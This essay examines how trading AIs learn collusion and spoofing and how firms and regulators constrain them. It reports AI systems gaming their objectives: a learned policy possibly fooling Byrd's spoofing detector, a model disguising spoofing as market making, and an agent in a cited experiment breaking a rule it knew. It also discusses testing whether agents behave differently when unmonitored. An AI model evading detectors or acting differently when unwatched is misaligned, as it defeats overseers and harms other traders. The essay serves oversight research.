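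The speculators in the main experiments also use identical software. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues say that this helps collusion but is not necessary for it, and that real firms may build on similar underlying models. They also doubt that a firm would upgrade to a better algorithm, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems to overestimate the firms' restraint, and therefore the risk to the public. In the table above, a speculator that stops colluding immediately gains $2,000. Trading firms have spent heavily for years to be slightly faster than one another, even though this also raises costs for all of them.

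What prices the systems learn to charge depends heavily on the learning method the firms use. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) compared several methods in a simulated pricing game. Systems that never stopped experimenting tended to learn nearly competitive prices, while those that gradually stopped, as in the work of Dou and colleagues, generally learned to charge more. More advanced methods don't necessarily prevent collusion. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), systems based on neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learning systems in some runs.

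Data from real markets could settle the matter, but Goldstein acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Wellman made a similar complaint ten years ago. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, as chair of the SEC, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not a measurement.

The findings on collusion are solid within the simulated markets. They held across a wide range of settings, and collusion through price triggers grew stronger when the systems had more information about the past. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right, because it shows that systems can come to collude when their only objective is profit. The work on planning extends this to bubbles. Nobody has yet shown that either has happened on an exchange.

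### What designers could have foreseen

Even a proof of concept narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because designers can learn from it some of the kinds of conduct that training for profit may produce. Kumar had already warned in 2016 that systems might learn to make money in dangerous ways that their programmers never intended.

The case for blame is strongest when a firm trains a planning system in a simulator full of trend followers, because the firm has then supplied all the conditions for the bubble. The firm can also check for the problem before the system trades. If the policy keeps buying shares when the price is already above the system's own estimate of their value, and sells them soon afterwards, the firm should ask who is expected to buy them. A firm is in a similar position if it gives a language-model agent a demanding profit target and access to confidential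 information. The 2023 experiment showed that knowing the rule may not stop an agent from breaking it.

It is harder to hold one firm responsible for price triggers, because they require at least two systems and each firm can inspect only its own. Still, a firm could train its system against a copy, force the copy to trade more for one period, and see whether the system retaliates. A vendor that sells the same learning software to several competitors bears more responsibility than any of its customers, because only the vendor knows that they all use it.

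The noisy case gives the least ground for blame. A designer would see modest orders and steady profits, which usually count as good risk management. The obvious precaution against price triggers is to limit a system's memory or complexity, but Dou and colleagues warn that this may strengthen its bias against large orders. The firm also has no motive to keep this bias, because its system would earn more without it.

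## How rules change what a system pursues

Developers who expect a trading system to learn to spoof can give it a rule against spoofing before it trades. They can do this in several ways, and their choice affects what the system does when spoofing becomes more profitable or somebody switches the rule off.

### Four ways to encode a rule

Suppose the developers want to stop the spoof from the opening example, which earns $8 with the help of bids for 5,000 unwanted shares. They could do any of the following:

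1. Remove the action. Without a "cancel" command, the system cannot withdraw its bids.
2. Block the action at the moment of choice. The system proposes an order, and separate software rejects it or replaces it with the nearest permitted one.
3. Subtract a penalty. If the developers deduct $10 for each spoof during training, this one scores −$2.
4. Scale down the reward. A detector, which is a model that scores how closely a sequence of orders resembles a forbidden practice, rates the spoof between 0 and 1. The developers multiply the profit by one minus that rating, so a spoof rated 0.9 scores 80 cents.

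Engineers call removing an action masking, and they call the separate check a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers masking, shields and penalties in its chapter on safety.

Removing or blocking an action does not change a system's objective. If the system learned to spoof before the firm installed a check, it will start again when someone turns the check off. Penalties and scaled rewards do change the objective. Once training has produced a policy that avoids spoofing, it will keep doing so even if the developers delete the penalty, until they retrain it.

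Scaling amounts to a penalty equal to the profit times the detector's rating. The rating can't exceed 1, so the penalty can't exceed the spoof's profit, as if a trader had to hand back the proceeds but paid no fine. An $8 spoof rated 0.9 still scores 80 cents, which beats doing nothing if no honest trade is available. But the penalty grows with the profit. If an honest trade would earn $1 and a busier market multiplies both profits by ten, the spoof scores $8 under scaling and the honest trade scores $10, so the system still trades honestly. Under a fixed penalty of $10, the spoof scores $70, so the system would choose it over the honest trade.

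### What a stricter rule costs

Developers often start from a limit and work out the penalty afterwards. Let "false demand" be the number of shares, in thousands, that a system bids for without wanting them. The constrained problem is then:

maximise expected profit, subject to expected false demand ≤ d

The Lagrangian combines the profit and the limit into a single score:

L = expected profit − μ × (expected false demand − d)

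The number μ, which can't be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. For any fixed μ, the term μ × d doesn't depend on what the system does, so maximising L means maximising profit minus a penalty of μ per thousand false shares. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers find the right μ. They train the policy with a trial value, raise μ if the policy exceeds the limit, lower it if the policy stays below the limit, and repeat. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), with unlimited data this procedure reaches the best policy that stays within the limit.

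For example, suppose that showing q thousand false shares earns 3.2q − 0.32q² dollars. Profit peaks at $8 when q is 5, as in the original spoof. Under a limit of 2,000 shares, the system earns $5.12, and relaxing the limit slightly would add profit at a rate of $1.92 per thousand shares. If the developers replace the limit with a charge of $1.92 per thousand false shares, the system maximises 1.28q − 0.32q² and again shows 2,000. The multiplier is therefore $1.92, which is also the rate at which the firm loses profit per thousand shares if it tightens the limit slightly.

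This is true in general. Write V(d) for the best profit possible under the limit d, and let μ be the multiplier for that limit. Provided the penalised problem and the constrained one have the same best value (mathematicians call this strong duality), no policy can score more than V(d) on L. So a policy that obeys some other limit e can earn at most V(d) + μ × (e − d), and therefore:

V(e) ≤ V(d) + μ × (e − d)

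Tightening the limit slightly lowers the best result by at least μ per unit, and loosening it slightly raises the best result by at most μ per unit. If V has no kink at d, both rates equal μ. Boyd and Vandenberghe give this proof in *Convex Optimization*. Economists call μ a shadow price. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 lifts the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2.

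A multiplier of zero means the rule costs the firm nothing, as with an honest market maker that has no use for false demand. A large multiplier means a loophole in the rule would be especially profitable, so developers should check most carefully there that the rule measures what they meant it to. The weight λ on risk in a trading objective works the same way, because raising it has the same effect as tightening a limit on risk.

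The limit and the penalty match only in the market the developers used for the calculation. The table shows what happens if spoofing becomes twice as profitable and the developers retrain the system without changing the rule.

| Rule | False shares in the ordinary market | False shares when spoofing pays double |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Penalty of $1.92 per thousand | 2,000 | 3,500 |
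| Limit of zero | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of $3.20 per thousand | 0 | 2,500 |

The system with the larger penalty had a spotless record until the market changed, much like a firm that treats fines as prices.

Even a limit may permit more than it seems to, because the standard constrained problem limits an average. Suppose the system can show either all 5,000 false shares or none. With an average limit of 2,000, its most profitable policy is to spoof at random on two occasions out of five. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such limits may have to be random. They distinguish average limits from limits that apply at every step, which are harder to learn and which developers often enforce with a separate filter. An average limit of zero would also rule out every spoof, because false demand can't be negative. But a detector rarely rates even honest orders at exactly zero, so developers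 would have to set the limit slightly higher.

### Side constraints and goals

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, drew a similar distinction in moral philosophy. He argued that other people's rights are side constraints on what we may do, not goals to promote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains this with a case in which someone is about to murder three people and you can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. If your goal were to minimise murders, you should kill the fourth person, but a side constraint against murder forbids it. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives, so the benefit to the three doesn't make up for what the fourth would lose.

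A system designed to minimise spoofing on an exchange might spoof once to drive a worse spoofer out of business. Penalising the system for its own spoofs removes that motive, but it would still spoof today if that prevented it from spoofing five times tomorrow. A limit on its average amount of spoofing can have the same result. A side constraint forbids today's spoof whatever happens tomorrow. The closest equivalents in a trading system are removing the action and blocking it every time. A system built this way conforms to the rule but does not respect anyone's rights in Nozick's sense.

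In a later chapter, Nozick relaxed the strict version and allowed people to cross a moral boundary without consent if they fully compensate whoever they affect. This is closer to a penalty set by the victim's loss. In trading, even this weaker version comes close to a ban on spoofing. A spoof produces nothing, so the spoofer can't gain more than other traders lose, and full compensation would always wipe out the profit. Nozick also thought that crossing the boundary requires consent where compensation is impossible or very difficult. That describes an order book fairly well, because the losses are scattered among traders who may not know that anyone spoofed them.

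*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from the claim that rights resist trade-offs "to some extent" to the claim that they resist them "entirely". Rights might block some trade-offs against other people's interests but still give way when the gain is large enough. A rule of this kind would be a large but finite penalty. The objection is a good one when breaking a rule could prevent a catastrophe, but a trading firm's profit is hardly that kind of gain, so an absolute limit on spoofing gives up little that matters morally.

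### Byrd's experiment

A limit on spoofing is only as good as the measure of spoofing it uses. A programmer can specify a maximum holding, but spoofing is harder to specify because each order is acceptable by itself and only the sequence is objectionable. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, therefore trained a detector on examples and used it to guide a trading system.

In Byrd's simulated market, 500 traders placed random orders around their private valuations, 500 compared the price with theirs, and ten fast traders predicted the price from the order book. A spoof could mislead only the fast traders. The system under test could buy a fixed number of shares at once, place a bid slightly below the market, sell its holding, cancel its orders, replace its bids with new ones near the current price, or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small cost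 for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained it for ten simulated days with Q-learning, the method used in the collusion experiments, then measured its results over ten more. He repeated this ten times.

To build the detector, Byrd wrote a program designed to spoof, ran it in the market, and divided every trader's record into sequences of twenty actions. He labelled a sequence as spoofing if the spoofing program had produced it. His final detector used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buying or the selling side. It made 37 mistakes on about 520,000 sequences that were not used in training.

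Byrd then compared several learned systems. One could neither place waiting bids nor cancel, so it could not spoof. Another had all six actions and no rule. A third had its reward for profitable trades scaled by one minus the detector's rating. For a fourth, the detector guided each choice directly. The software added each possible action to the system's recent history, asked the detector to rate the result, and gave the action this weight in a random draw:

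weight = e^(estimated value × (1 − rating))

This is a softer form of blocking. With made-up values of 3 for a spoofing action and 1 for an honest one, a system without guidance would pick the spoof 88 per cent of the time. If the detector rated the spoof at 1, the system would still pick it 27 per cent of the time, because the spoof's weight would be e⁰, which is 1 rather than zero.

The table gives the average results in dollars, along with those of two fixed programs that Byrd wrote for comparison. The last column gives the results for the order-book trader closest to the exchange, which had the fastest connection of the ten.

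| System | Profit | Detector's rating | Order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, honest | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 | 1,985 |
| Learned, unable to cancel | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Learned, no rule | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Learned, guided choice | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Learned, scaled reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 | −10,882 |
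| Fixed, spoofing | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 | −14,827 |

Without a rule, the system discovered spoofing without being told about it. However, one of the actions Byrd had given it, keeping unfilled bids close to the market, suits spoofing well. Guidance cut the detector's rating by more than 90% and left the system with about forty times the honest program's profit. It also ended the unguided system's rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when another trader filled its spoof bids.

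How much profit the rule costs the firm is less clear, because the answer depends on the size of bid used for comparison. Byrd tested the unguided system with six sizes, and the $61,764 comes from the largest, 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, it earned $120,997. The rating of 0.755 is an average across all six sizes, for which the mean profit was about $87,000. Byrd doesn't say which size the guided systems used. Guided choice therefore kept 35 per cent of the unguided profit in his comparison, 25 per cent of the average and 18 per cent of the highest. By any of these measures, the firm gives up most of what it could have earned, so it would have a strong incentive to weaken the detector.

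### Does a low rating mean acceptable conduct?

Byrd concludes that the guided systems learned not to spoof, but he explicitly equates spoofing with a high rating from the detector. The other traders' losses give some reason to doubt his conclusion. Order-book traders lost $83,964 when trading alongside the system with guided choice, about fifty times what they lost alongside the honest program. The fastest of them made money alongside both systems that could not spoof, but lost $12,070 alongside the guided-choice system, close to its loss alongside the deliberate spoofer.

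A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Suppose a system behaved like the deliberate spoofer 5 per cent of the time and like the honest program otherwise. Its average rating would be about 0.042, almost the same as the guided system's, but it would earn only about $3,000. The guided system earned seven times that, so it must have found a strategy much more profitable than honest trading with an occasional spoof.

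The guided system may have found an innocent strategy. Neither of the honest systems in the table ever placed a waiting bid, but the guided system could place genuine ones below the market price to try to buy cheaply. Fast traders would react to those bids too, and could lose money. The same losses would follow if the system had learned a form of spoofing that the detector didn't recognise. The replay with an imaginary seller could distinguish the two, since an honest bidder would accept having its bids filled.

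The detector can also be wrong about honest traders. It learned from sequences such as a purchase, several bids, a sale and then cancellations. The pension fund that changed its mind about a share did those things in that order, so the detector would probably give it a high rating. The detector also ignores the size of orders, so it would treat bids for 50 shares and for 5,000 alike.

Systems can also learn to satisfy a detector while continuing the practice it was built to find. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) cites a simulation in which a model learned to pass its spoofing off as market making. A detector that is accurate on ordinary orders may be much less accurate on orders that training has selected for their low ratings. The detector's 37 mistakes in half a million are therefore weak evidence about the guided systems. Byrd himself warns that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour it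 detects.

### An agent with moral rules

Developers can also write moral rules in a form that the system can reason with. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, built a trading agent that stores beliefs about the market, desires about its portfolio, and a list of values such as protecting the environment. It also stores which trades support or conflict with each value, and moral rules that label trades as moral or immoral. Ranked principles then determine which trades the agent may make. The first permits a trade that is possible, desirable and moral, and not also immoral. If no trade qualifies, the second drops the requirement that the trade be moral. The third drops the requirement that it be desirable, as long as it is moral and not undesirable.

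This design has no multiplier, so no amount of profit can make the system choose an immoral trade. The label "immoral" works as a side constraint, and the label "moral" determines which of the remaining trades come first. Developers can choose a different principle, though. Cointe and colleagues give the example of always taking the most profitable action that breaks as few rules as possible, which turns the rules back into a goal.

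In their experiment, two such agents traded in a simulated market with eight agents that only speculated and others that traded at random. The ethical agents classed trading shares in EDF, the French energy company, as both moral and immoral, because nuclear power helps against climate change but isn't renewable. None of their principles permitted an immoral trade, so the agent whose portfolio Cointe and colleagues examined never traded EDF, and couldn't even sell any EDF shares it had started with. It classed only trades in Legrand, an electrical-equipment company with an environmental label, as moral, whether buying or selling, so it did a lot of both. Few investors who care about the environment would want either result, but anyone can trace each to a particular line in the agent's rules, which is impossible with the numbers inside a learned policy.

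Cointe and colleagues name spoofing as a harmful practice, but their test covered only which shares the agents traded. Their design might suit a rule against spoofing unusually well, because it gives each agent an explicit list of desires. A developer could class a bid as immoral unless the agent would want it filled, which is close to the legal idea of an intent to cancel. A policy that learned only from profit has no such list for the rule to refer to. Cointe and colleagues leave open how much profit the agents' ethics cost them.

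### Agents behind a gate

Recent designs mostly put the rule outside the system. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) surrounds a learned hedging agent with a transparent safety layer, and its checklist calls for explanation records that internal auditors can read but not change. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading design in which software treats each of the agent's orders as a request, which it can block or replace with the nearest order that fits the current limits. The limits are firm when an order arrives, but the developers chose some of them beforehand by weighing trade-offs. One condition was that the software wrongly block no more than 20 per cent of requests.

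In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured what such checks achieve with language-model agents. They ran 1,680 simulated sessions in which one of two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, either bought a set number of shares or quoted both bids and offers. Each session lasted twelve minutes, and the model made a decision every minute. In some sessions a gate checked each order, and in some the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct.

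Every alert came from a self-match, in which a model's new order traded against its own earlier quote. Neither model set off an alert for anything resembling a spoof. Without a gate or a reminder, self-matches happened in 10 of Sonnet's 30 market-making sessions. They never happened with the gate, which rejects any order that would cause one. Because the detector and the gate test for the same thing, the absence of alerts shows that the gate works but is almost no evidence about the agent. Automated searches also found strategies that evaded the simulator's conduct rules. A learned detector caught all of those tested, but it also flagged 15 per cent of a large honest market maker's sessions.

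The gate reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15 per cent. Most of this reduction had little to do with the alerts. Of the 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on how many prices the agent could quote at once, and only 16 would have been self-matches. A firm that looked only at the alerts and the total lost trading would not see that it could relax the quoting limit and still block self-matches.

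The reminder is a different kind of rule because it neither removes an action nor changes a reward. Without the gate, it reduced Sonnet's sessions with alerts from 10 in 30 to 2 in 30, with no clear loss of trading. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without the reminder. Adding the reminder made no detectable difference to Haiku's alerts, but Haiku traded about a fifth less.

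## How firms and regulators limit trading systems

A gate between the agents and the market was optional in *TradeGauntlet*, but the law usually requires a firm that trades on a regulated exchange to have several checks of this kind.

In the EU, most of the duties come from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The main American rule for shares, SEC Rule 15c3-5 (the "market access rule"), applies to brokers instead, because every order for an exchange has to pass through one. It covers a broker's own trades as well as its customers'.

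ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm is trading by algorithm if a computer decides the timing, price or size of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. This definition clearly covers a language-model agent that sends orders, but not a program that only suggests trades for a person to enter by hand.

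### An order's journey to the exchange

An EU firm has to test a new trading system away from the live market before using it. The tests should show that the system behaves as the firm intends, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. A separate conformance test checks that the system communicates correctly with the exchange's computers. Firms must also check every year that their systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months.

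A firm has to repeat the tests after any material change. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. A policy retrained after every trading day changes about 250 times a year, so the firm would have to automate the tests or stop retraining it.

Once the system is live, each order has to pass automatic checks on its way out. RTS 6 requires five:

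- a price collar, which rejects orders too far from the market price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares for each order
- a limit on how many messages the system sends
- a throttle, which switches a strategy off after it has run a set number of times, until a member of staff switches it back on

The American rule is less specific. A broker's controls must stop orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication. Neither set of rules specifies numerical limits, so each firm chooses its own. ESMA adds that traders must not be able to override these "hard blocks" themselves or get round them by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. It also recommends "soft blocks", which warn a trader before an order reaches the hard limit.

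While the system trades, both the trader in charge and someone from an independent risk team must watch it, with alerts that reach them within five seconds. The firm must also have what the European Commission calls "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders if something goes wrong. Surveillance software then checks the day's orders for signs of market abuse and must produce its alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work.

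An EU firm reviews all these arrangements once a year, and its senior management approves the result. In the US, the broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The UK goes further in holding individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises UK markets, can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove this failure, so a manager is not at fault merely because a trading system caused a breach. Firms have also had to certify each year that the people who approve and monitor trading algorithms are fit to do so, though the Treasury proposed in 2025 to remove this requirement from legislation. Unlike a volunteer who accepts the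 blame in advance, a senior manager should have the power to stop the system.

These duties apply only when a regulated firm places or handles the order. A hobbyist who trades American shares has a broker, who must check the orders, but someone whose agent trades from a cryptocurrency wallet may have no broker.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented failure of such controls happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The details come from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

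One of Knight's programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

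In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, which Knight intended to delete. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened, the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. The system went on trading while staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the companies and had sold about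 $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74 without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls, some of them very simple:

- Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.
- No software compared the orders leaving the program with the orders that had entered it.
- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders.
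- The screen that staff used to monitor risk did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that named the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not usually read them.

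Other traders were affected too, some getting worse prices than they otherwise would have and others getting better ones. In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule.

Knight's program malfunctioned, which is different from learning to spoof. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, makes a similar distinction for AI models. He uses "model failure" for a model that doesn't do what it was asked to do, and "model misspecification" for cases where what it was asked to do turns out to have been a mistake. Knight's program was nothing like a neural network, but it failed in the first way. A policy that learns to spoof because its objective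 counts only profit is misspecified.

A malfunction like Knight's costs the firm money, so the firm has a selfish reason to prevent it. Any of the missing controls would have cost far less than the $460 million Knight lost. Profitable misconduct gives the firm no such reason, and controls that respond to losses will not detect it. One group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but such a limit would not have stopped a strategy that earned $8 each time.

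The repairs also differ. Knight's engineers could restore the program's intended behaviour. But a learned policy may have no earlier version that traded honestly, so its developers would have to change how they train it.

### Why the spoof passes every limit

Suppose the firm in the opening example accepts orders worth up to $1 million at prices within 5 per cent of the market, and allows 100 messages a minute. The system buys its 100 shares, bids for 5,000 more, sells at the higher price and cancels the bid. The table shows how each control applies to these steps.

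| Control | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Faulty messages, erratic orders, breakdowns under stress | The spoof, unless the simulated traders react to the order book and someone looks for misleading bids |
| Price collar | Bids one cent below the best bid, well inside the collar | The system does not want to buy at that price |
| Size and value limits | Bids worth $499,950, about half the limit | The system does not want the shares |
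| Capital limit | A possible cost of about $500,000, which the firm can afford | The system will probably cancel before it has to pay |
| Message limit | About 24 messages | What the messages are for |
| Throttle | Thousands of repetitions a day | The difference from honest market making, which also repeats |
| Live monitoring | A holding of 100 shares and a small gain | Any reason to look more closely |
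| Kill switch | Nothing until somebody uses it | Cancelling the bids is also the last step of the spoof |
| Surveillance afterwards | The whole sequence of orders | Whether the trader was a spoofer or the pension fund |
| Yearly review | Whether the controls exist and work as described | Individual spoofs |

The spoof passes the limits because they check one order at a time, or a simple total, and each order is acceptable alone. Stricter limits would not help much. If the firm cut the maximum order value to $100,000, the system could post five bids for 1,000 shares each, and the order book would show the same 5,000 shares. Only surveillance checks the sequence of orders, and it produces an alert after the buyers have lost their $9.

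Knight had no software comparing the orders leaving its program with those entering it. Such a control would have detected that Power Peg was buying shares no customer had asked for. ESMA now expects a similar check whenever a system splits up a large order, to ensure that the pieces together do not exceed the original. A firm could build a better check by extending this idea to unfilled bids and requiring each system to state how many shares it is trying to acquire. The pension fund would state several thousand, so its bids would pass. The spoofer aims to end the day with no shares, so its bids for 5,000 would fail unless it stated a false target. The firm could discover that later by checking what the system did with the shares it bought.

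This would work for a fixed program or a language-model agent that plans its trades. Market makers would need a different rule because they have no fixed target. The rule would also be harder to apply to a learned policy that produces only orders and has no target to state. For such a policy, the replay with an imaginary seller is still the better test. EU firms already need surveillance software that can replay their orders, but to run this test they would have to connect the policy itself.

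### What supervisors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that use algorithms to trade with their own money. All ten had adequate price and size limits and other checks on outgoing orders. When releasing a new system, many began with small pilot trades and watched them closely.

Most of the weaknesses were in testing and staffing. Some firms tested whether an algorithm worked but relied mainly on later surveillance to detect misconduct. Others ran simulations that covered too few kinds of market. Firms that used a vendor's algorithm relied on the vendor to simulate it. In some firms, compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders, or a handful of people had to investigate a large volume of alerts.

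One would expect this pattern if firms are better at preventing losses than at preventing profitable misconduct. Ten firms are too few to prove it, and they varied a lot. But the FCA had already named conduct risk as an area for improvement in a 2018 review, so the problem has lasted at least seven years. After the latest review, the FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm has put something right, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

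ESMA's briefing followed a similar exercise in 2024, which EU regulators began because of a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The regulators found that most firms had built checks into their trading, but that practices differed and were not always robust. Under the resulting guidance, which is not binding, firms should consider the risk from trading signals generated by reinforcement learning or generative AI when they set their limits, and must be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. This is hard to do when a trading policy consists of millions of numbers. The EU's AI Act adds little because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

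ESMA also says that a firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with RTS 6. Some American platforms, by contrast, place all the risk of an AI agent's decisions on retail customers. But making each firm responsible does not help regulators notice that several competitors have bought the same learning software. The UK has a regime for supervising suppliers that the financial system depends on. In April 2026 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A minister said the government expected to name the first suppliers that year.

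Concern about autonomous agents grew during 2026. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. By June, the Bank's Sarah Breeden was saying that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across a whole market.

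These would fill a gap, since a firm's own switch cancels only that firm's orders. In November the committee warned that many agents responding to similar information could make markets more volatile and cash harder to find, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A market-wide switch suits that danger, but it would be useless against a spoof worth $8, which never disturbs the market enough for anyone to consider using the switch.

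### Hall's proposals

Jonathan Hall asked in his 2024 speech what would happen if neural networks chose and carried out trading strategies themselves. He stressed that this was only a possible future and that the views were his own. Flo, one of his two imaginary systems, makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Hall feared that Flo might learn to collude, or learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start worsening shocks. It might show no sign of this until a crisis.

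He proposed three kinds of safeguard. First, firms should train such systems extensively, test them in a sandbox alongside other learning systems, and set tight limits on their risk and losses, with human monitoring and a kill switch. Second, firms should train the systems to follow the regulators' rule book, and repeat the training so the systems do not forget it. Third, firms should run stress tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and keep running them because a system can change as it learns from its rivals.

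The sandbox is probably the most useful addition to the present rules. It can reveal strategies that need a second system to respond, such as price-trigger collusion, provided the other systems in it resemble the rivals that the tested system will meet. A conformance test cannot reveal these strategies because it involves only one system and an exchange.

Training on the rule book is less certain to work. Hall took the idea from Anthropic, which trained a language model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. A language-model trader could learn a rule book this way, but a policy trained only on order-book data could not. Hall suggested that regulators could make the training compulsory but doubted that they needed to, because they already hold trading managers responsible for what their algorithms do. In his view, a manager who chooses a complex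 model over a simpler one cannot excuse a bad outcome by saying that the model behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it.

Hall also wanted tests of whether a system values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". In a simulator, developers could lower the chance that the simulated regulator detects a spoof, retrain the policy and see whether it starts to spoof. If it does, it had been avoiding spoofing because of the risk of detection. With a language-model agent, they could mention in passing that surveillance is down for the afternoon. The agent would fail if it then behaved differently, but good behaviour would be inconclusive because the agent might have recognised the test.

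In November 2026, Hall warned again that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

### Should trading agents have to register?

In 2015 the legal scholar Gregory Scopino proposed that US regulators register software that does the work of a human intermediary in the futures markets. People who take customers' futures orders generally have to register, which involves a background check and an examination. When a firm replaces them with software, those checks no longer apply, and the firm no longer has an employee who might refuse an illegal instruction.

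Regulators could use a register to learn which kinds of algorithm trade on which market, which Goldstein and Wellman both say researchers don't know. They could also see when several competitors use the same learning software. A regulator could require systems to pass the replay test to be registered, and suspend any that failed, even if nobody could prove what the owner intended.

Deciding what to register is difficult because a policy that retrains every night is slightly different each morning, and changing one sentence of a language-model agent's instructions can change how it trades. A firm whose system loses its registration could retrain a near copy and apply again. Registration could also encourage firms to treat the agent as the responsible party, which Véliz warned against.

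Existing rules already meet part of this need by tying the information to firms and people. In the EU, firms and exchanges keep records that identify the algorithm behind an order. Most of the firms in the FCA's review kept full inventories of their algorithms, often with each one's purpose and owner. In 2017 the brokers' regulator FINRA began to require the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at its member firms to register as securities traders, so someone who builds the system has at least had to learn what manipulation is. The most practical version of Scopino's proposal may be to give regulators access to these inventories and add test results to them, with a named person answerable for each entry.

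### Does compliance make a system ethical?

One can reasonably argue that a trading system that obeys all these rules behaves as ethically as anyone can ask. Markets are artificial, and the rules help to decide what traders owe one another. People can rely on the orders in the book partly because spoofing is illegal, so a system that never spoofs gives them what they are entitled to expect. The system has no conscience beyond the rules, and a firm that added its own moral standards might just impose its preferences on everyone else. RTS 6 also requires firms to test their systems, monitor them, be ready to stop them and review how they performed, which is much of what a careful person would do with a powerful machine.

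The case against starts with Knight, whose compliance department assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. According to the SEC, staff had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order-sending program malfunctioned. Later that year another Knight system used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could fail in similar ways. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" for complying, when the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintended drafting error. Nobody seems to have been dishonest, but for more than a year the firm put more care into its compliance paperwork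 than into checking its software.

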